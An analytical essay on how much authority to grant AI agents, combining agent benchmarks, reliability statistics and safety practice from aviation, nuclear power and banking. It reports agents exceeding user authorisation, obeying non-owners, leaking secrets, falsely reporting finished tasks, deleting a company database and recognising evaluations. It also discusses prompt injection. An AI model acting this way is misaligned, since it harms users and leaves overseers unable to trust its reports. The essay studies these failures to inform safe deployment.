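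The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with consistency, robustness and predictability would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They sensibly prefer to treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. But the safety score is itself an average over tasks, so it can hide the same agent. A manager would do better to look at the counts of low-, medium- and high-severity violations, which the researchers also publish for τ-bench.

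The severity score also depends on what the agent can reach during the test. If the test has no tool for deleting a database, even a terrible agent may get an excellent score. That score is no evidence about the risk once a company gives the agent a credential like the one in the PocketOS accident.

### Overstepping, and failures without a category

An agent can complete its task and do something nobody asked for on the way. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to detect this. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and turned them into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. Each task comes with a list of actions the user has not authorised.

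In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. An ordinary benchmark would record a success. The researchers left such actions technically possible to see whether agents would hold back on their own.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. Agents overstepped their bounds in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within bounds. More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate.

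The harness made a difference, however. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and in 18.9% in the third. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another can't assume the score will be the same.

Researchers compared 91 pairs of matched tasks in which an unauthorised action was harmful in one version and harmless in the other. Agents took that action in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference small enough to be chance. One of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, held back significantly more when the action would cause harm. The other three showed little sign of taking more care when more was at stake, so a manager who relies on such care when setting permissions is taking a risk.

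The other comparison, which covers 87 pairs, is between malicious injections and ordinary pressures that arise during work. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious injection (17.6%), so testing only against attackers would miss a large part of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had overstepped and put some pressure on the agent in each. But the count includes only the actions they had listed in advance, and no run lasted more than five minutes, so it would leave out an agent that did something else it shouldn't have or overstepped only on the second day.

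In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures without first listing which ones to test for. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 their own virtual machines, email accounts and memory, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run any command. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

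The eleven cases include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, got stuck in loops that wasted computing resources, and spread a libellous claim to one another. One agent was under pressure to keep a secret that was in an email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

The agent obstructed its own work, broke no obvious rule and left the secret where someone might still find it. It is hard to imagine a benchmark with a category for this failure. A success rate can count only the failures testers thought to look for, so this case is better evidence than any success rate that agents fail in ways their testers did not foresee.

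The experiment can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were trying to cause trouble, the software was buggy, and the agents had far more access than a careful company would give them. The agents also resisted several attacks, including a prompt injection sent to all of them and a request to help forge emails. Once somebody has reported a failure, developers can test for it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 44 documented cases.

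In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to give an agent more authority because of its track record. If the support agent's three-month clean record is based only on its own reports, the manager has much less evidence than she thinks. She needs to compare the reports with the database and the bank account.

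### Newer agents are more reliable, and what that justifies

These shortfalls may be temporary. The newest models in the Princeton study broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and their confidence better predicted their success. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March, half their October rate. METR expects horizons at very high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because its 50% and 80% trends are similar. The 50% horizon has doubled roughly every four months, and at that pace a 99.9% horizon of one minute would become eight minutes within a year.

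Progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Still, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

High accuracy makes an agent's outcomes consistent well before that accuracy is perfect. By the Princeton team's own formula, an agent that succeeds on 99.9% of attempts must score at least 0.996 for consistent outcomes, however its failures are distributed. The team therefore gives too little weight to the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway when it answers that this is true only at perfect accuracy. High accuracy still does not make the remaining failures harmless.

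Better scores justify some decisions. At $2 a check, checking every refund pays only if more than 2% of them would go wrong. The manager can usually learn from a few hundred realistic test cases whether the error rate is nearer 5% or 0.5%. If it is 0.5%, she can stop checking each refund and rely on a daily limit.

She can also use scores to choose between models, provided she tests each one in her own harness with her own tools and her customers' wording. If an agent is reliably more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, she can let it handle the tasks it is sure about and send the others to a person. The Princeton researchers recommend a similar approach for whole deployments, in which an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed trial to live work. They say such scores should complement human oversight and sandboxed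 testing, not replace them. They also warn that a consistent, well-calibrated agent may still pursue goals its user does not share.

A bad test score is stronger grounds for removing a permission than a good score is for granting one. If the agent overstepped in even one of 100 realistic trials with access to the database, the manager has enough reason to take the access away. If it overstepped in none of them, she has learned that it probably oversteps no more than a few per cent of the time. That is good enough for refunds, but a permission that could cost $5 million would require a limit thousands of times lower.

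## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare disaster

For any test record with no failures, a simple formula gives an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. Calculating this limit is the most direct way to test the premise that nobody can establish in advance how likely an agent's worst failures are.

### The rule of three

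Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its runs, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next. It gets through one run without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves:

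p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. An agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing the clean record. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n need not be 95%, because it also depends on what it was reasonable to believe before the test.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in their operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

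The table applies the rule to the support agent, which handles 1,000 tasks a day.

| Clean runs | Time to collect them at work | 95% upper bound | How often the agent might still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 3 hours | 2.3% | 23 times a day |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 0.3% | 3 times a day |
| 90,000 | 3 months | 1 in 30,000 | Once a month |
| 3 million | 8 years | 1 in a million | Once in 2.7 years |
| 110 million | 300 years | 1 in 37 million | Once a century |

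A perfect score on the Princeton team's 26 airline tasks, run five times each, would give the 130 clean runs in the top row. But the 2.3% bound would be too low, because five attempts at one task are not independent trials. If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, the repeats add nothing, and 26 clean tasks leave a bound of about 11%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for workplace agents, accounts for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, to calculate its margins of error.

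After three months without a bad edit, the manager still cannot rule out that the agent would destroy the database once a month on average. If she would accept a 1% chance of losing it each year, she needs to test for the time in the bottom row of the table, which is longer than the company is likely to last.

### Software that must almost never fail

Airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a claim by running the software until it failed. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the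 average wait would still be 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates fell with each bug that programmers removed, and extended the trend to the required failure rate. Finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They did find an exception for programs that receive only one input a day, which take about 1.3 years to check to the same standard if each test runs in a tenth of a second. They set this aside because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, but it is more useful for agents. If the support agent could make only one database edit a day, a 1% annual risk would allow one disaster in 36,500 edits, and 110,000 clean test edits would be enough instead of 110 million. A company can therefore make a permission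 much easier to test by letting the agent use it less often.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system with a clean record will last. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the system run for a time t₀ without a failure, then:

chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

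The system has an even chance of running safely for as long as it already has. An observer must therefore watch a billion hours of safe running before expecting a billion more. By this formula, 90 clean days give the support agent about a 20% chance of getting through the next year (90 days out of 455). That estimate is probably too low, because most managers know something about an agent before they deploy it, but the 90 days themselves add very little to what they know.

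The two papers established how little anyone can demonstrate by testing alone before a system goes into service, but neither proved that software can't be this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by this result but complained that others had turned it into a fixed limit that the two had never set, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. They also noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the automatic marking.

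The same is true of agents. If a test run costs ten cents, another invented figure, three million runs would cost $300,000, which a large company could afford, but the 110 million runs would cost $11 million, more than twice what the company would lose with the database.

The best-known modern version of the argument is about self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same test for injuries or crashes, which are far more common, would take only a few million miles. Measuring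 the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

### Why the true risk may be higher than the bound

The rule of three assumes that each test run is an independent sample of the work the agent will actually do. Agent tests rarely meet this assumption, and most of the ways they fall short make the agent look safer than it is.

Tests usually leave out some of what real users do. Suppose 1% of the support agent's real tasks are of a kind no tester thought of, and the agent destroys data in one in 100 of those. Its failure rate is then one in 10,000, yet it could pass three million tests and appear 100 times safer than it is. Even a record from real work loses much of its value when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from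 winter to summer driving. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Even then, on a cautious calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

Replacing the model changes conditions too. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives a software update. The new version needs about 19 million more miles to support the same safety claim if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse than the old one, and 170 million if she is only 80% sure. A support agent whose vendor swaps in a new model every few months will never build up an eight-year record with any one model.

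Attackers are a worse problem, because they choose the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Among ordinary customers, a message that makes the agent delete records might turn up once in a billion tasks, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Even if a prompt injection works only one time in 10,000, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test record therefore can't put a limit on the failure rate, because attackers can change that rate. Attack testing is still worth doing because it finds weaknesses, but if the testers find no way in, the company has learned only that their methods didn't work.

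Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than expected by chance, apparently because some inputs are harder than others. Two copies of one model have much more in common than two programs written by different people. If a company uses a second copy to check the first, and each misses one dangerous message in 1,000, both will miss one in a million if they fail independently. But if both miss the same messages, the pair still misses one in 1,000.

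The last difficulty, specific to AI, is that a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which came from tests. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model from each company scored highest in its family.

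The evidence conflicts on whether models that recognise a test behave differently as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews that evidence. In a 2025 study, researchers changed how strongly models registered that they were being tested. This changed the models' behaviour on safety questions, but the size and direction of the change varied. A 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models found at most small effects. The uncertainty already has practical consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

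A model that recognises a test may behave worse than it otherwise would, because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real, but a cautious manager has to consider the case where it behaves better. If an agent recognises 95% of its tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would act in real use, three million clean runs contain only 150,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on the disaster rate rises from one in a million to one in 50,000.

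### Large fleets, near misses and prior knowledge

A popular agent soon produces far more evidence in use than any test. Suppose 10,000 companies each use the same support agent for 1,000 tasks a day. The agent completes three million tasks in about seven hours and 110 million in 11 days. Because these tasks are real, there is much less reason to worry that they are unrealistic or that the agent behaves differently because it recognizes a test.

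Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, questioned why Kalra and Paddock's 400-year estimate assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that this changes the question. Kalra and Paddock asked how to show that a car is safe enough for mass use, but a fleet that large would show this only after the car was already in mass use.

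The distinction matters for agents because some companies have to bear the risk while the evidence comes in. If the true rate is one disaster in a million tasks, an average of three of the 10,000 companies will lose their databases in those first seven hours. The premise that nobody can know the odds in advance is strongest for the companies that adopt an agent first, because a company that waits a year can learn from what happened to the others.

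The company has to be careful about which other companies it counts. If only 100 of them let the agent edit a database, accumulating three million relevant tasks takes a month instead of seven hours. Their records must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs without this detail can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. And because every company runs the same model, a new kind of attack could hit all of them in the same week, even after a year without failures at any of them.

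Releasing a system gradually reduces the number of people exposed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new airliner. At first, the certifier needs enough confidence only for six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support flying more aircraft in the next period. But this relies on good prior evidence that the design is sound. Without any, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an agent that has completed 90,000 tasks without a failure a 91% chance of completing the next 9,000 without one. The remaining 9% chance of a failure within nine days is acceptable if a failure costs $100, but not if it costs $5 million.

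Counting near misses can shorten testing much more. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND report, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags prevent most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year.

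Suppose 999 of every 1,000 attempts by the support agent to delete the database fail. To keep losses below one in a million tasks, the company only has to show that the agent tries in fewer than one task in 1,000. That takes 3,000 tasks without an attempt, or three days of testing.

The reduction in testing depends entirely on the ratio of 999 to one, so the company needs to know why the attempts fail. If a separate program blocks them, engineers can test that program. If they fail because the agent has so far picked up the wrong passwords, the ratio could collapse once it finds the right one, as an agent did at PocketOS. Similarly, human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars less and less often, but Zhao and colleagues consider that trend useful for planning, not as an argument for safety.

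Prior knowledge offers a different kind of help. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor states how probable she thinks every possible failure rate is, and then updates these beliefs on the evidence. With no failures to learn from, her answer depends heavily on beliefs she may have chosen for convenience. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks her for much less. She states only her confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some very good level ε. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. If she wants to show that the rate is no worse than p, the least favourable case puts all her doubt just above p, where clean runs have the most trouble ruling it out. After n clean runs:

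odds that the rate is acceptable ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Suppose the manager is 90% confident before testing that the agent destroys the database in at most one task in 100 million. Her odds are 9 to 1. She wants to be 95% confident, or 19 to 1, that the rate is at most one in a million, so the clean runs need to multiply her odds by only 2.1. That takes about 755,000 runs, which is two years' work for the agent instead of eight. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs 5.2 million runs, more than the rule of three requires. For cars, Zhao and colleagues get 69 million and 476 million miles with the same two starting confidences, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. However long the clean record, the method never supports a limit lower than ε, the rate assumed before testing (here, one in 100 million).

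*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against this sort of caution, saying it is "better to be candid than conservative" because worst-case figures can mislead people who use them in later decisions. For example, if the manager treated the three-month bound of one in 30,000 as her best estimate, she would put the expected loss at $167 a task and would probably never use the agent. She should use a candid estimate to compare average costs, but she also has to ask how wrong it could be, because the company would not survive the disaster.

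She can't base her 90% confidence on the agent's test record, because she would then be counting the same evidence twice. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety systems that are separate from the machine learning and simple enough for engineers to verify, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The support agent's equivalent would be a database account that cannot delete records, or a backup the agent can't access.

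## How aviation, nuclear power and banking combine assumed failure with failure rates

Long before AI agents existed, engineers and bank regulators had to plan for failures of airliners, reactors and large banks that were too harmful to accept even once and too rare to measure beforehand. Regulators in these fields make designers and bankers assume that certain failures will happen, and use measured failure rates for much of the rest.

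### Any one part of an airliner may fail

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes its fail-safe design concept in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers. A manufacturer must assume that any single part or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and must show that the result would not be catastrophic. This applies even to a part that has never failed in service. The FAA makes a few narrow exceptions, such as for a failure that it agrees is so physically implausible that it will never happen.

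In the early years of aviation, regulators relied on rules like this alone. As aircraft gained more systems whose failure could bring them down, the FAA began in 1982 to add numerical probabilities. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
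| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can check a failure rate of one in a billion by running software until it fails. Hardware manufacturers can reach that rate by combining parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. An airline can collect enough flying time to measure each part's rate. This calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently, so the FAA treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

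Complex software needs a different method, because nobody can test every state it might enter. The more severe a malfunction would be, the stricter the development process manufacturers follow, and a good test record does not move a program to a less strict level. DO-178, the industry's software standard, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that has no effect on safety.

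In a few cases the FAA skips the probability calculation. Its brake rule, for example, allows a single failure to at most double the aircraft's stopping distance. The FAA considers this safe enough without an estimated failure rate, because brakes fail in too many different circumstances for anyone to calculate a meaningful one. This is very close to a pure assumed-failure rule. The support agent's refund limit of $5,000 a day likewise caps the loss without anyone having to predict how the agent will go wrong.

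### The Boeing 737 MAX and a misjudged severity

The system depends on people judging severity correctly, and Boeing misjudged it badly. Two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected how the aircraft handled near a stall.

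Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the design history of MCAS in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At first, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that commercial flights rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

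MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down during a normal flight. Boeing had considered this possibility and rated it major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. Neither rating required a second sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor under the fail-safe concept already in the FAA's 1988 guidance.

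The American regulation itself was less clear. Boeing's (2022) safety analysis of the stabiliser system compared it with the European rule, which prohibited any catastrophic failure resulting from a single failure. The American rule required only that such failures be extremely improbable. An advisory group recommended changes to the American rule and its guidance in 2001, but the FAA did not finish revising them until 2024.

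The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examines the numbers in Boeing's safety assessment. The target for a hazardous failure was one in 10 million. Boeing factored in a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail about once in 10,000 hours. The review team, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, objected that this was not a standard way to use the one-in-1,000 figure. Boeing was also comparing the failure rate with the target for the wrong severity, so even a perfectly accurate rate would have been of little use.

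The severity rating depended on pilots correcting a false activation within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. At that speed, the original 0.6-degree limit would have stopped a false movement after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. The new limit let it continue for about nine seconds. Raising the limit therefore made safety depend much more on pilots responding quickly.

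The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second assumption. The assumption came from guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction to expect and what to do about it. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. A Boeing engineer then asked whether to raise the rating to catastrophic, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

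The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each command separately, not to the total. If the pilot briefly used the electric trim switch to correct the aircraft, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again five seconds later, according to the FAA's review of the redesign. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

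In agent terms, Boeing limited a permission but overlooked the authority gained by using it repeatedly. The support agent's daily refund limit guards against the same problem.

Accounts differ on how much Boeing told the FAA about the enlargement. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during flight tests. But the international team found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion to low speeds. According to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the US Transportation Department's inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the changes, including the greater power to lower the nose.

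Boeing employees wrote in 2013 that if they emphasised the MCAS software as a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact", so they chose to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Even the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor. Yet the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A company could likewise follow every step of the assumed-failure rule for an agent and still get the wrong answer if it underestimated the worst-case loss or never updated the estimate after adding a permission.

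The measured-reliability rule would not have prevented the first crash either, because the MAX had already carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident. Bellamy (2019) reports that the international team found Boeing's design lacked "limits of authority" that could have helped the aircraft tolerate a fault. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and can activate only once each time they detect a steep angle. These changes limit what the software can do when something goes wrong, so the aircraft relies less on the pilot reacting in time.

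### Reactors: assumed accidents first, probabilities later

The designers of early nuclear power plants had few accidents to learn from, so regulators chose some severe hypothetical accidents and required every plant to withstand them. The classic example of these "design-basis accidents" is a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Under the legal definition of design bases, quoted in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (1999) from NEI, an industry group, engineers derive a part's requirements from the effects of a "postulated accident". A designer cannot leave the pipe break out of the analysis by arguing that the pipe is very strong.

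The single-failure criterion in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* adds a second assumption, that one of the safety components meant to deal with the accident also fails. The commission requires one electricity supply on the site and another from outside, each sufficient if the other is not working. The on-site supply must also work after any one of its own parts fails. As in aviation, several failures with a single cause count as one.

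This criterion does not depend on how reliable the parts are. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and needs only one. The plant passes whether each pump fails to start once in ten attempts or once in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 100 in the first case and one in a million in the second.

In 1975 a team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen published the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team traced chains of events that could melt a reactor's core, such as a leak followed by a failed pump and an operator's mistake, and estimated how often each chain would occur. They found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that safety reviews had mainly focused on.

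The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was of this less dramatic kind. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The single-failure criterion could not cover this, because it is about whether the plant can survive a broken safety component, and the emergency cooling was working when the operators reduced it.

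But designing for assumed failure protected the public at Three Mile Island too. The containment building, which engineers had designed for a large pipe break, kept most of the radioactive material inside during a sequence of events they had not planned for. A limit on damage can work even if nobody foresaw the cause, whereas a risk assessment covers only the chains of events its analysts think of. A review panel had also concluded in 1978 that the Rasmussen study greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The NRC kept both methods, and under its 1995 policy, probabilistic risk assessment complements the older requirements.

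Assumed accidents can be too mild, however. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011 was much higher than the one its operator had prepared for. A single wave could reach nearly all of the plant's backup systems, and the water disabled most of the backup power. Like Boeing, the operator had underestimated the worst case. The NRC now has a separate rule on mitigating events beyond the design basis.

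Software poses a similar problem because one design error can disable every copy of a safety system. Under the NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary*, engineers must analyse a single malfunction with deliberately pessimistic assumptions because it falls within the design basis, but they may use a best estimate for a defect in a digital design, which falls beyond it. Allowing a best estimate may be reasonable for simple, thoroughly checked control software, but it would be a poor model for agents because their defects are much more common and much harder to find.

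### A bank must survive the collapse of any one borrower

Banks have to hold capital, which is money from shareholders and other investors that absorbs losses. Under the risk-based capital rules, the amount depends partly on how likely each borrower is to default. With a supervisor's approval, large banks can estimate that probability from their own lending records, so a borrower with a better record usually ties up less capital. The average loss on a loan is:

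expected loss = chance of default × share of the loan lost × amount owed

Suppose a bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital, the best-quality kind, lends $4 billion to a company that has a one-in-2,000 chance of defaulting each year. Even if the bank would recover nothing after a default, its expected loss is only $2 million a year, which the interest easily covers. But if the company defaults, the bank loses 40% of its Tier 1 capital at once.

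*Large exposures*, an international standard from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. A counterparty is a borrower or anyone else who might owe the bank money. The bank in the example could lend the company no more than $2.5 billion. The limit is 15% for loans between the largest, globally important banks. A borrower's perfect repayment record doesn't increase the limit, but the bank can lend more if it raises more capital.

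The Basel Committee explains that risk-based capital is not enough because the minimum requirements assume a bank has spread its lending over an infinite number of tiny loans, so that no single default matters much. According to FSI's *The treatment of large exposures in the Basel capital standards* (2018), a bank with a strong capital ratio may still fail if one counterparty does.

Counterparties that are likely to fail together count as one. They may have the same owner, or one may sell much of its output to another and have no alternative customer. A bank can subtract a qualifying guarantee from its exposure to a borrower, but it must then add the guaranteed amount to its exposure to the guarantor. This ensures that the bank still counts a risk it has passed to somebody else.

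The limit exempts lending to governments, which do sometimes default. It also doesn't protect a bank from several unrelated failures at once, since four borrowers at the 25% limit could together wipe out all its Tier 1 capital. Risk-based capital is more useful against that danger because it responds to the quality of the whole loan book, so a bank needs both rules to be safe.

### What carries over to agents

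The two methods do different jobs in each field:

| Field | Failure that people must assume | What has to survive | What failure rates add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Any one part, or several with a common cause | The aircraft | How rarely combinations of failures must occur |
| Nuclear power | A listed accident plus one failed safety component | Core cooling and containment | Which chains of smaller failures matter most |
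| Banking | Any one borrower or linked group | The bank | How much capital to hold against other losses |

Regulators in these fields assume failure when they set basic requirements, such as whether an aircraft needs a second sensor or how much a bank may lend to one company. Measured failure rates inform the remaining decisions and can reveal weaknesses in those requirements, as they did for reactors. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is the fixed-ceiling version of the rule, in which reliability counts only below a limit set by the worst-case loss.

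The treatment of linked failures also applies well to AI agents. If a company runs ten support agents on the same model, each with a $5,000 daily refund limit, the same malicious message might deceive all ten. The company should count them together, as a bank counts linked borrowers, with a combined daily limit of $50,000. If it can bear a loss of only $5,000, the ten agents have to share that amount.

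The comparison is weaker for how things fail. A valve sticks at random, and only open, closed or somewhere in between, so engineers can list the effects. An agent with a general login can take any action the login permits, in any order, and an attacker who deceives it will look for the most damaging one. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events its safety assessments cover. A company assessing an agent has to include sabotage, and has to treat "a single failure" as the misuse of all the agent's permissions together at the worst possible time.

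MCAS is a closer parallel than the valve. The software worked as designed and did harm because it acted on a false reading, much as an agent might act on a false instruction in a customer's email. But an attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, can choose when to strike and adjust the false input to get past a second check.

Under the FAA's standard, an aircraft manufacturer has to show that two failures are independent before multiplying their rates. A company could hardly show this for an AI agent and a second model that checks it, since both read the same malicious text. By that standard, the company should treat their failures as a single failure.

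Banking copes better with deliberate harm. Unlike a valve, a borrower can choose its actions, so it may default through fraud as well as bad luck or incompetence. The large-exposures limit applies in all three cases because it depends on how much the bank is owed, not why the money is lost. But a borrower can't lose more of the bank's money than it owes. The damage an agent can do has no such cap, as PocketOS discovered when its agent found a token that gave access to the whole account.

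An advocate of earned autonomy could reply that an agent is more like a pilot than an aircraft part. Airlines decide who may fly mainly by training, regular checks and experience, even though a pilot can destroy the aircraft. The co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 did so deliberately in 2015, killing all 150 people on board. The objection is fair because safety-conscious industries do give people dangerous authority based on their records.

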